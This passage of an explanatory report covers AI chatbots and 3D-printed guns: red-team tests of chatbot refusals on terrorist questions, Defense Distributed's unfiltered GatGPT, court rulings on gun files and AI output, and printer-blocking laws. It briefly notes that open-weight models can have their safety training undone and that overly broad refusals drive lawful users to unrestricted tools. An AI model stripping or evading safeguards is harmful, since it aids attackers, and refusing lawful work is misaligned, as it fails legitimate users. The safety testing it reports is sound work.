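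Whether a model was open-weight did not determine how safely it performed. Claude, a closed model available only through Anthropic or its partners, ranked among the safest, but so did Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom. The test included only four closed models, so one unusually good or bad result could change the comparison a lot.

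The two models without safety training also make the overall figures somewhat worse. If every model received the same number of questions, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of the time rather than 57%, which is still low for questions drawn from real terrorist use.

Tech Against Terrorism campaigns on this issue and offers to help developers fix the faults it finds, so it has some interest in alarming results. But another campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, had similar findings in an earlier test. Most of the chatbots it tested gave guidance on weapons, tactics and targets, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

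Experts disagree about how much such answers matter. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster DW, the terrorism researcher Rueben Dass says that would-be attackers can easily find information on printed guns without AI. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, agrees that a determined person will find most of it, but argues that chatbots make the search faster and easier and can act as a coach. The test partly addresses Dass's point, because the graders compared the replies with a web search. But they graded only the text, and nobody checked whether the replies helped a person do more. An answer that looks useful may still leave a beginner stuck, as Smith found with his drone.

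### Models built to answer

Refusals by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't bind Defense Distributed, because each company controls only its own products. Each company's usage policy is a contract with its customers, its training affects its own models, and its filters run on computers that it or its partners operate. A developer who builds a model to answer questions about guns can write different rules, train for different replies and leave the filters out. GatGPT was designed without filters, an absence the OECD noted in 2023.

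Anthropic and OpenAI would have some power over GatGPT if it depended on their models. Anthropic's policy applies to businesses that build products on Claude and to the people who use those products, and OpenAI's rules on weapons would forbid a gun-design tool built on ChatGPT. Both companies also restrict the use of their models' answers to train other models, so Defense Distributed couldn't copy ChatGPT's engineering skill into GatGPT this way without breaking OpenAI's rules. But a company would have to notice a violation before it could act, and closing the account would not erase a model that Defense Distributed had already trained.

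An open-weight model would free Defense Distributed from even that dependence. People who download such a model can undo its safety training. The two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's test show how much difference this can make. Tech Against Terrorism still opposes a ban on open models. It wants governments to track the altered versions, and it wants developers to test their models for terrorist misuse before release.

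Overly broad refusals could also give GatGPT the commercial edge that Wilson described to The Weekly Reload Podcast, because a shop owner who can't get answers from ChatGPT is an obvious customer. If lawful users switched to an unrestricted model, they would help fund a product that answers everyone else too. Refusing only to help design guns would give them less reason to switch.

### What refusals can still do

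The best argument for refusals is that they cover the tools most people already have. A refusal might have mattered in the Tumbler Ridge case even if another model would have answered. A fifteen-year-old, or someone who is curious or angry, may try only the chatbot on their phone. Finding a specialist model, getting permission to use it or running one at home takes more effort than some people will make.

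A refusal can also prompt the company's staff to look at the account. But the prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to report users who reveal a plan to hurt others.

Refusals may also keep the best engineering help away from gun designers for a time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which did well in the tests on ordinary objects, come from companies that forbid their use for weapon design. If their refusals hold, a developer like Defense Distributed has to work with whatever models it can download or afford to train. Open-weight models are also improving, and refusals will matter less as those models become able to do the same work.

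## What the law can reach: the gun, the file and the model

AI companies' refusals apply only to their own products, but a law can bind Defense Distributed whether or not Wilson agrees. American legislatures have long regulated guns, and courts have heard disputes over gun design files since 2015. Both have barely begun to consider AI models that produce such files.

### The gun

Federal law places few restrictions on people who make guns for their own use, if they can legally own them. It requires a licence to make guns for sale, and it bans guns that metal detectors can't detect. Licensed manufacturers must put a serial number on every gun, but individuals who make guns for personal use don't have to. The coverage of the WASP doesn't make clear whether Wilson's team made it as a licensed manufacturer or for personal use.

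None of these rules depends on who designed the gun. Someone who prints a pistol designed by GatGPT has the same duties as someone who prints the Liberator.

ATF's 2022 federal rule on home-assembly gun kits applies to businesses, not people who print guns for themselves. According to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026), companies that sell kits or partly finished frames and receivers (the parts that federal law treats as the gun itself) must get a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks.

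In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The question was whether the Gun Control Act of 1968 allowed ATF to count kits and unfinished parts as firearms. The gun-rights lawyer Halbrook (2025) explains in *Supreme Court Decides VanDerStok* that because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, ATF could win if its definitions validly applied to at least some products. The Court gave no opinion on particular products.

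On 17 August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor in Fort Worth ruled for Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He found that the rule violated the Second Amendment and was too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which requires that people be able to tell what a law forbids.

Both decisions can stand because a federal rule needs authority from Congress and must also respect the Constitution. The Supreme Court considered only whether the rule had that authority. Defense Distributed (2025) had pointed out in a brief to O'Connor that the justices never mentioned the Second Amendment or the Due Process Clause. Josh C reports in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* that both sides agreed the constitutional questions were still open.

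O'Connor's order is also narrow. It stops the government from enforcing two provisions against Defense Distributed, the foundation and its members, and only for four of Defense Distributed's products. The Signal's *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions* (2026) reports that other people still have to follow the rule, although its headline suggests the rule is no longer in force.

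Some press accounts are more misleading. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling* attributes the Supreme Court's decision to a similarity to First Amendment restrictions, but the case was about the Gun Control Act. The Tom's Hardware headline *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* gives O'Connor's grounds roughly correctly but implies the rule was about printing. Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun*, had to assure readers that the judge had not legalised all printed guns.

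O'Connor's Second Amendment reasoning could still help people who print guns. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision, a government that restricts conduct covered by the amendment must show that the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The Justice Department cited colonial rules on testing gun barrels and old laws on storing gunpowder. O'Connor answered that those laws mainly prevented accidents and had little to do with tracing homemade guns. He added that Americans commonly made their own guns when the country was founded.

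He may have relied on that history too readily. Making a gun in the eighteenth century took a gunsmith's skill, so legislators had little reason to worry about people making guns without it. O'Connor also noted that the parties did not appear to dispute that the Second Amendment covers making guns, but another government might dispute it. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) remarked on the "novelty" of a right to make guns free of any major regulation, but left the question undecided. She was writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes New Jersey and Delaware.

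The vagueness finding is open to doubt too. ATF listed eight factors, such as time, expense and expertise, for judging how readily someone could turn a part into a gun, but didn't say how to weigh them. O'Connor thought this came down to "guesswork and intuition". But when Defense Distributed called New Jersey's law on gun files vague, Krause replied that courts resolve difficult cases by looking at the evidence, and that a law is vague only if nobody can tell what the prosecution has to prove. ATF's test is looser than New Jersey's, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. The government would have to win on both grounds to overturn O'Connor's order completely.

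Supporters of stricter rules have also had trouble in court. Four days after O'Connor's decision, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, dismissed a suit in which the state and the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, argued that ATF's rule didn't go far enough. Clough (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Tosses Calif. Ghost Gun Suit Over Standing* that the judges found neither plaintiff had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue.

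State bans matter more to someone printing a WASP, because some forbid making or possessing the gun itself. CoastTV's *Federal judge strikes down Delaware ghost gun restrictions as unconstitutional* reports that on 10 September Judge Maryellen Noreika blocked Delaware's bans on possessing certain guns without serial numbers, making untraceable guns and printing guns at home. She reasoned that a right to keep guns includes some protection for acquiring them, including by making them. She left in place the state's rules on selling and transferring untraceable guns.

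Delaware has asked her to reconsider. The state's attorney general argues that the Second Amendment doesn't protect making a gun and that, even if it does, requiring a serial number burdens that right only incidentally. The Firearms Policy Coalition, which brought the case with two gun owners, replied in November that a recent amendment to the law still doesn't protect people who make their own guns. The coalition also lists a Third Circuit case number, so the dispute may reach Krause's court.

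The argument about serial numbers could lead to a compromise. A state might have to let people print guns but be allowed to require a serial number on each one. That would help police trace the guns of people who complied, but those people wouldn't face a background check unless the state also required one.

### The file

In its 2013 demand, the State Department treated putting a gun file online as an export, because people abroad could download it. Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked the court to let it publish its files while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, upheld the refusal.

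The appeals judges compared the harm of delaying publication with the harm of allowing it, without deciding whether the files were speech. In the passage that Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says Prior Restraint Is Perfectly Fine* (2017) quotes, they accepted that Defense Distributed had a strong First Amendment interest, but reasoned that a delay would be temporary and that nobody could reverse publication. They added that the world was not yet "awash" with the ability to make untraceable guns with virtually no technical skill.

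That reasoning gets weaker as files spread, because stopping one publisher then prevents less. It could be stronger for an AI model that gave beginners help they can't get from existing files. The government would need evidence of such help, though, and there is none for GatGPT.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018. The government settled that July, giving Defense Distributed permission to publish and almost $40,000. A State Department spokesperson said the Justice Department had advised that the government would probably lose on First Amendment grounds, but no court confirmed that prediction.

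In 2020 the Trump administration moved control of most civilian gun exports, including the related files, from the State Department to the Commerce Department. States sued to keep the files under the State Department. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the states in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Commerce's rules still restrict putting a gun file on the open internet if a machine can use it with little or no further work, though the Slashdot headline *US Court Says 'Ghost Gun' Plans Can Be Posted Online* suggests general permission to publish. Wilson says DEFCAD has to check who its users are because of these rules.

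States then tried to control the files within their borders. New Jersey sent Defense Distributed a letter in July 2018 demanding that it stop publishing gun files for state residents. In November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who isn't a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The law covers design files and certain other digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed now excludes people in the state who don't have a federal firearms licence.

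California allows government lawyers to sue people who knowingly distribute gun-making code to unlicensed people in the state, with some exceptions. In February 2026 the state and San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation, the designers' group Holladay belongs to, and CTRLPew, the company behind his website. Defense Distributed is not a defendant, but a win for California would encourage the state to use the same law against DEFCAD. Holladay's defence that the files are only information raises the question that New Jersey's case has left open for eight years.

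Courts spent much of that time on where to hear the New Jersey case. A Texas judge dismissed it, the Fifth Circuit revived it, and a Texas court then sent the claims against New Jersey's attorney general to a court in New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit later asked for them back, but the New Jersey court refused. The Third Circuit ruled on the speech claim in February 2026.

Three earlier appeals decisions had differed on how far code is protected as speech. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held in *Bernstein* that the source code of a professor's encryption program, the form that people write and read, was expressive because cryptographers used such code to state ideas and check each other's work. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened. The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger* (2000) and protected source code in general, comparing it to a musical score,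 which most people can't read.

In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs could be speech between programmers. It still upheld a law against distributing the program, because the law targeted what the program made a computer do.

Defense Distributed used these cases to argue that all code is speech. Krause disagreed. She treated whether the First Amendment applies to particular code as a separate question from whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. The person who claims protection must first show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. She noted that robbing a bank isn't protected speech, even though it may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery.

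She told courts to consider what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates. A designer who sends a colleague a file to discuss why a part has a certain shape can reasonably claim to be communicating ideas. The claim is much weaker if the designer sends the same file to a stranger who loads it into a printer without looking at it.

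Krause didn't decide how the test applies to Defense Distributed's files. The company's complaint listed file types and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it didn't explain which files the law restricted or what they expressed. The company had turned down an earlier chance to add these details. It argued that design files are "mere information stores" that produce nothing automatically, but that argument doesn't show what ideas the files convey.

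Everytown Law's *In groundbreaking decision Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier to regulating distribution* overstates the decision, because a better complaint might succeed. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* more accurately calls the decision narrower than a ruling that all gun design files lack protection. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the decision as an opening for technology companies, because the court confirmed that some code is speech.

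Defense Distributed argues in its petition to the Supreme Court that Krause considered the code's function too early. Under the approach in *Junger*, New Jersey would have to show that its law serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary, whereas under Krause's approach a publisher can lose before the state has to justify its law. Her test places a heavy burden on people who share code, but the alternative would make a court examine free speech whenever a government regulated software in a car or a kitchen appliance. New Jersey might win under either approach, as the defenders of the law challenged in *Corley* did.

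The Supreme Court has shown some interest in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). According to the docket, New Jersey first chose not to respond, the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of early December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

In Delaware, Noreika followed Krause's approach and upheld the state's ban on distributing gun files because the challengers had not provided enough evidence that the code was expressive. Under her ruling, Delaware can't punish residents for printing a gun but can punish someone for sending them the file. One could argue that a right to make guns includes a right to the necessary files. New Jersey's challengers made a similar argument, but Krause dismissed it for lack of standing because none of them claimed that the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

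### The model

A ban on distributing files is written for cases where one person gives a file to another. GatGPT fits that description as long as Defense Distributed runs it for users. If GatGPT sent a finished design file to an unlicensed person in New Jersey, the company would probably be distributing a forbidden file, even if no employee had seen the design. The company could argue that the user created the file by asking for it. No court has decided who distributes a file in that situation.

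The state would have a harder case if Defense Distributed published GatGPT itself. Besides design files, New Jersey's law covers instructions "stored and displayed in electronic format as a digital model", meaning a digital model of an object. An AI model's files consist mostly of numbers that determine how it responds, and nobody could display them as a gun. Krause also read the law as excluding the vast majority of code. So the ban on files probably wouldn't cover GatGPT, and people who downloaded it could generate designs at home without anyone sending them one. They would still need a licence to print a gun in New Jersey.

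A legislature could write a law about AI models that design guns. Defense Distributed would presumably argue that the model is speech, and judges would have to decide whether Krause's test applies to the model, to each answer it gives, or to both.

Courts have said little about whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida said she wasn't prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

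Mark Walters, a gun-rights radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation that he had embezzled money from the Second Amendment Foundation. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the circumstances would not have taken the answer as fact. She did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's output was OpenAI's speech. Florida's 2026 suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting may require a court to address that question more directly.

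There are good arguments for and against treating a model's answers as the company's speech. A company chooses what to train its model on and which answers to reward, much as an editor shapes a magazine. But it doesn't choose the particular answer a user gets, and may not know what it is. Even if the company isn't speaking, the user may have a right to receive the information, which would protect GatGPT's answers without treating the software as a speaker.

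GatGPT's advice probably has a better claim to protection than its design files. Krause cited a case that contrasted a book about mushrooms, which expresses ideas, with an aeronautical chart, which pilots use as a tool. An explanation of how guns work is like the book, while a print-ready file is like the chart. If courts accept that comparison, legislatures could restrict GatGPT's designs more freely than its advice, even though the advice may help a beginner more.

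Publishers can sometimes be sued over advice, too. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. Wilson has made no such concession. He says he wants people to have access to guns, which is different from wanting them to commit murder.

### Laws written for AI companies

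The best-known state AI safety laws almost certainly don't apply to GatGPT. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training at that scale costs far more than Defense Distributed is likely to have. The law's most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is more than a thousand times what DEFCAD's membership fees bring in. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

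The computing threshold could matter if GatGPT is an adapted version of another developer's very large model, because California's definition counts the original training as well as later changes. Even then, the law addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon and more than 50 people die, which is a different kind of danger from a model that designs single-shot pistols. Lowering the threshold would bring in many small developers but still wouldn't require any of them to refuse requests to design a gun.

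Lawsuits after an injury may be a more realistic threat to a small company. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 generally shields gun makers and sellers when criminals misuse their products, with an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. New York wrote a 2021 law to fit this exception, requiring the industry to take reasonable precautions against trafficking and other misuse. The Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge in June 2026, and at least nine states have passed such laws, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law*.

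New York has already used its law against companies that sold ghost gun parts. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court’s Cert. Denial In NSSF v. James Paves The Way* describes a suit in which the state alleges that distributors sold tens of thousands of unfinished frames and receivers to New Yorkers. The law would be difficult to apply to GatGPT, because a design file is neither a gun nor a physical part of one. But Defense Distributed could lose its federal protection from lawsuits for the same reason. A victim could then sue under ordinary negligence law and would have to show that GatGPT's help contributed to the injury.

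Another federal law, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. It might protect DEFCAD when a designer uploads a file, but it is less likely to cover a design that GatGPT produces, because Defense Distributed's own system created at least part of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on this.

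### Who answers for the WASP

Wilson's claim that the WASP is entirely the AI's work does little to reduce his organisation's legal responsibility, because his staff requested, approved and built the gun. The laws on making, possessing and distributing guns apply to people and companies, and GatGPT can't hold a licence or pay damages.

The claim could even weaken Defense Distributed's free speech argument. If an employee used GatGPT as a drawing tool to express an idea, and the company chose to publish the result, the file has human speakers much like the Liberator's. It is harder to say whose idea the file expresses if the AI did everything. The company could still say that publishing the file was its own expressive choice, as a museum might when it displays an object it didn't make. But under Krause's test, the company would have to explain what it was expressing, which it declined to do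 for its earlier files.

A federal appeals court held in 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright in the United States. Crediting GatGPT with the whole design would therefore mean that nobody could claim copyright in it. Wilson may welcome that, since he believes nobody should own gun designs. Other designers would keep their rights in anything GatGPT had copied.

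Responsibility will be less clear when the user is a stranger. Suppose a member asks GatGPT for a pistol, prints it without changes and loses a finger when it breaks. The member chose to make and fire the gun, but may have had no way to see the fault. Defense Distributed, which trained the model and offered it for this purpose, may never have seen the design. Conway let product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's app proceed, so an injured user could try a similar claim about GatGPT's lack of safeguards. No court has ruled on such a claim about a gun designed by AI.

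## Blocking gun designs at the 3D printer

A gun designed by GatGPT still has to be made on a machine. In 2026 New York and California passed laws aimed at stopping guns at that stage. Both rely on printer blocking, which is software in a 3D printer that detects gun parts and prevents them from being printed. Unlike a chatbot's refusal, printer blocking would apply equally to a design from GatGPT, a file from DEFCAD and a shape the user drew by hand. Neither requirement is in force, and possibly neither ever will be.

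### The New York and California laws

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, from the trade site 3DPrint.com. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Assembly Bill 2047, on 26 September. The table uses the statutes as given in Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, the New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026).

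| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers, and machines that cut shapes from a digital design | 3D printers |
| What the software must block | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, major components, conversion devices | Guns and conversion devices |
| What has to happen first | A state working group recommends standards, and the state writes rules | ASTM International publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible, and the state writes rules |
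| Start of the sales ban | One year after the rules | One year after the rules |
| Exemptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, if the attorney general approves | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |
| Penalties in the text | Court orders, refunds and private lawsuits, plus $5,000 per product for "gun industry members" | None |

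If New York uses all the time the law allows, the ban will start in 2029, about three years after the law takes effect. But if the working group decides that blocking isn't technically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

California's timing depends on ASTM International, a nonprofit that sets voluntary technical standards. The state's Department of Justice must start checking for a suitable standard by July 2027. If it found one immediately and took the full two years to write rules, the ban would start in July 2030. If it found one in July 2029, the ban could start as late as 2032. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

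The penalties are weaker than they first appear. New York's $5,000 penalty applies only to a "gun industry member", and it isn't clear that a company selling ordinary printers is one. California's bill originally had fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), shows that the June version also made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. Legislators removed both provisions before the Assembly's final vote, which LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026) records as 60 to 18. California might still enforce the ban through its general law against unlawful business practices.

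Tom's Hardware's *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* reports that existing printers are exempt. Their owners won't have to add blocking software, but the law bans anyone from selling a printer without it. The final text drops the June version's exception for private sales of older machines. Unless the state restores that exception, Californians may be unable to sell their old printers legally once the ban starts.

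The law may also cover more businesses than its supporters suggest. Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way* says it focuses on future sales of consumer printers, but legislators dropped an exemption for printers sold only to engineering companies. Prop makers also objected to the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026). They won an exemption, but it would not cover a workshop that also used its printer for furniture.

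No lawsuit against either printer requirement had been reported as of early December 2026. The suit that gun-rights groups filed against New York in August, covered in the Washington Examiner's *Gun rights groups sue New York over Glock ban*, concerns pistols. A challenge to the printer requirements may come once rules are issued. The California committee saw little Second Amendment risk because the bill regulates machines, not guns, but it was unsure about the First Amendment because the state would be requiring companies to include particular code. The committee wrote in June, before the Texas and Delaware rulings on homemade guns, which give challengers a better Second Amendment argument.

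### How a printer could recognise a gun

To print an object, a user normally loads a design file into a program called a slicer, which divides the shape into layers and writes instructions for the printer. Blocking software could check the design in the slicer or the instructions when they reach the printer. *C3PO* (2018), an early proposal, considered two versions. In one, the software turns the instructions into pictures and examines the pictures before printing starts. In the other, cameras view the object from three directions during printing, and the software stops the printer once it identifies the object as a weapon with high confidence.

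Either way, the software has to tell gun parts from everything else. It can compare each print job with a list of known gun files. The simplest method calculates a short fingerprint of the file and looks for a match on the list, which is fast but finds only exact copies. A looser method looks for similar shapes. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops such technology, says this kind of search is mature and ready to use (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*).

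The alternative is a classifier, an AI model trained on examples of gun parts and harmless objects to identify which a new shape more closely resembles. A design that GatGPT has just generated can't be on a list yet, so printers would have to rely more on a classifier.

Both approaches need a good collection of gun designs. New York's law authorises a state library of them, including scans of guns police have seized, for companies and experts who develop blocking software. California's restrictions on distributing gun files don't apply to people who share them solely for this purpose.

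The most useful published accuracy figures come from *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, a Columbia University test of four detectors. It measures them by "area under the curve", the chance that a detector gives a random gun file a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Score | Time per file |
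|---|---|---|
| Mathematical signature of the shape | 1.0000 | 107 milliseconds |
| AI classifier using images | 0.9989 | 119 milliseconds |
| AI classifier using points in space | 0.9938 | 46 milliseconds |
| Exact-copy matching | 0.50 | 1 millisecond |

The mathematical signature missed 2 of about 4,000 gun files and flagged none of 1,000 harmless ones. The researchers also tried to fool the detectors, and no single type of attempt lowered any of the first three below about 99%.

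Printago, a print-software company that refuses to scan its customers' files, predicted that error rates would be "enormous". These results are hard to square with that prediction, but they don't settle the matter. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless files would still have about a 5% chance of checking 1,000 of them without a mistake (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05), and it would stop about 3,000 harmless jobs in every million.

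The test results also depend on which harmless files are used. A detector would find it easy to distinguish gun parts from a thousand vases, but harder to distinguish them from a thousand pipes, brackets and levers. Some parts could go into either a gun or a lamp, and no detector can tell which from the shape alone. Photocopiers can block copies of banknotes much more easily, because banknote designers add patterns for machines to detect.

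### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose people send a million jobs to their printers and 100 of those jobs are gun parts. (These numbers are invented.) If the software is right 99% of the time on both kinds of job, it catches 99 of the 100 gun parts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless jobs, which is 9,999. Fewer than 1% of the 10,098 flagged jobs are gun parts.

More generally, if b is the share of jobs that are gun parts, s the share of gun parts that the software catches and f the share of harmless jobs that it wrongly flags, then

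share of flagged jobs that are gun parts = bs ÷ [bs + (1 − b)f]

The first row below is the original example, and each of the others changes one assumption.

| Gun parts per million jobs | Gun parts caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Total flagged | Gun parts among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 10,049 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01% | 199 | 50% |
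| 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 19,800 | 50% |

Most flagged print jobs are harmless, as with a chatbot's filter, so catching fewer gun parts hardly changes the number flagged. Lowering the false-alarm rate reduces it a great deal. A single accuracy figure such as "99%" therefore isn't enough to judge a product, and a standard would need separate limits for missed gun parts and false alarms. The June version of California's bill required separate limits, but the final law leaves the matter to ASTM and the state.

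Most users might tolerate even the false-alarm rate in the first row. Someone who prints 200 harmless objects a year would lose two of them to false alarms, or one every five years if the rate were 0.1%. But the false alarms wouldn't be spread evenly among users, because software usually produces the same result for the same file. A small business whose best-selling bracket looked like a gun part might be unable to print it at all.

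Human review could correct such mistakes. Thingiverse, the library whose owner removed gun files in 2012, uses AI to flag suspicious uploads and leaves the decision to a person, according to Tom's Hardware's *3D printing companies turn to AI to block production of ghost guns*. A website can wait for that decision, but home users want to print right away. Spending five minutes on each of the 10,098 flagged jobs would take about 840 hours, and the reviewers would see thousands of private designs.

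### Whom blocking might stop

California already forbids people to print guns without a licence, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 2047, wants to stop the guns "at the source". Everytown, the bill's sponsor, told the committee about people a gun shop should turn away. They included a San Jose teenager arrested with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns, and a man on probation for domestic violence whose printer was still running in a closet when investigators arrived.

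David Tobin, who runs a hobbyist organisation, objects that everything the lawmakers want to prevent is already illegal, and that the state should enforce its existing laws. Printing a gun is indeed illegal in California, but his objection doesn't answer Everytown's argument that blocking the print could prevent a crime that the police would otherwise discover later, if at all.

The California Rifle & Pistol Association told the committee that skilled people would get around the blocking software and that criminals would buy printers in other states. Bill Decker chairs the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both laws, but he also expects the software to fail. He told Lieb, "it's not going to work." Wilson has announced a tool meant to defeat such software.

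Decker is probably right about committed gun makers. One of Everytown's own examples is a 22-year-old in Santa Rosa with three printers and more than 165 guns, and someone making guns on that scale has good reason to keep an old printer. Decker estimates that there are already over 3 million printers in the world, and neither law requires their owners to change them. Blocking is better suited to stopping a teenager with a new printer and a passing interest in guns. It could be worthwhile if it stopped many people like that, and the June version of the bill allowed for imperfect detection.

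Even then, blocking designs at the printer would affect only part of the ghost gun supply. Law enforcement officials told the Los Angeles Times that ghost guns built from kits are far more common than printed ones. But Everytown's *Printing Violence* argues that printing accelerated as regulation made kits harder to get. New York's law should at least improve the evidence on printed guns, because it requires police to report the ones they recover. ATF's national figures don't count them separately.

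### Cost, privacy and open-source software

The California Rifle & Pistol Association also warned the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the June bill's testing and paperwork would raise printer prices and harm small businesses. The worry about small firms is reasonable. If adding the software cost $1 million (an invented figure), a manufacturer that sold a million printers could recover it by charging $1 more for each, while one that sold 2,000 would have to charge $500 more. A shared detector built on New York's library would reduce the difference. Computing time looks like less of a problem, since the detectors in the Columbia test took about a tenth of a second per file, though a cheap printer might be slower.

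The software may also burden printer owners outside the two states. The Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that manufacturers will add it to printers for every market, because New York and California are too large to ignore. Printers would then block lawful jobs for hobbyists in states that allow printed guns.

The strongest objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, is about privacy. Its campaigner Rory Mir calls New York's requirement "surveillance and censorship" in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026). If a printer sends each design to a remote server for checking, it also sends artists' unfinished work and companies' unreleased products. One existing product, 3D GUN'T, goes further. It records the details of each job so that the authorities can trace unauthorised printing,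 according to *Daring AM Software Advances Aim to Curb Illegal 3D Printing of Firearms*. The Manhattan district attorney cited that product in March 2025 when he asked the printer manufacturer Creality to block guns.

Neither law requires or forbids uploads or records. A check that runs entirely on the printer would answer most of this objection, but an offline printer would miss updates to the list of known guns, so manufacturers might prefer a permanent connection. Requiring the check to run on the printer and keep no record of harmless jobs would protect users better than leaving the choice to manufacturers.

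Many hobbyists use printers with open-source software, which anyone can read, change and replace. Blocking is harder to enforce on these printers because their owners can remove the check. To prevent that, a manufacturer might lock the printer to approved programs. EFF's *Print Blocking is Anti-Consumer* (2026) warns against giving companies an excuse to write "untouchable code". The same lock could keep out a competitor's software or stop an owner from repairing the machine.

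The June version of AB 2047 offered a partial answer. It listed a design in which the printer accepts jobs from only one program, but told those writing the standards to consider designs compatible with open-source software. It made removing the check a crime only if the person intended to make guns, so hobbyists could have altered their own printers for other reasons. With that provision gone, regulators who want to prevent tampering may rely more on locks.

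An open-source hardware maker quoted in Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* argues that nobody makes lathes "phone home" before they turn metal, and that the state should prosecute people who make illegal things instead of regulating tools. The definition in New York's law seems broad enough to include computer-controlled lathes, so their manufacturers may soon have to add a check for gun designs, though the check might not need to contact a server.
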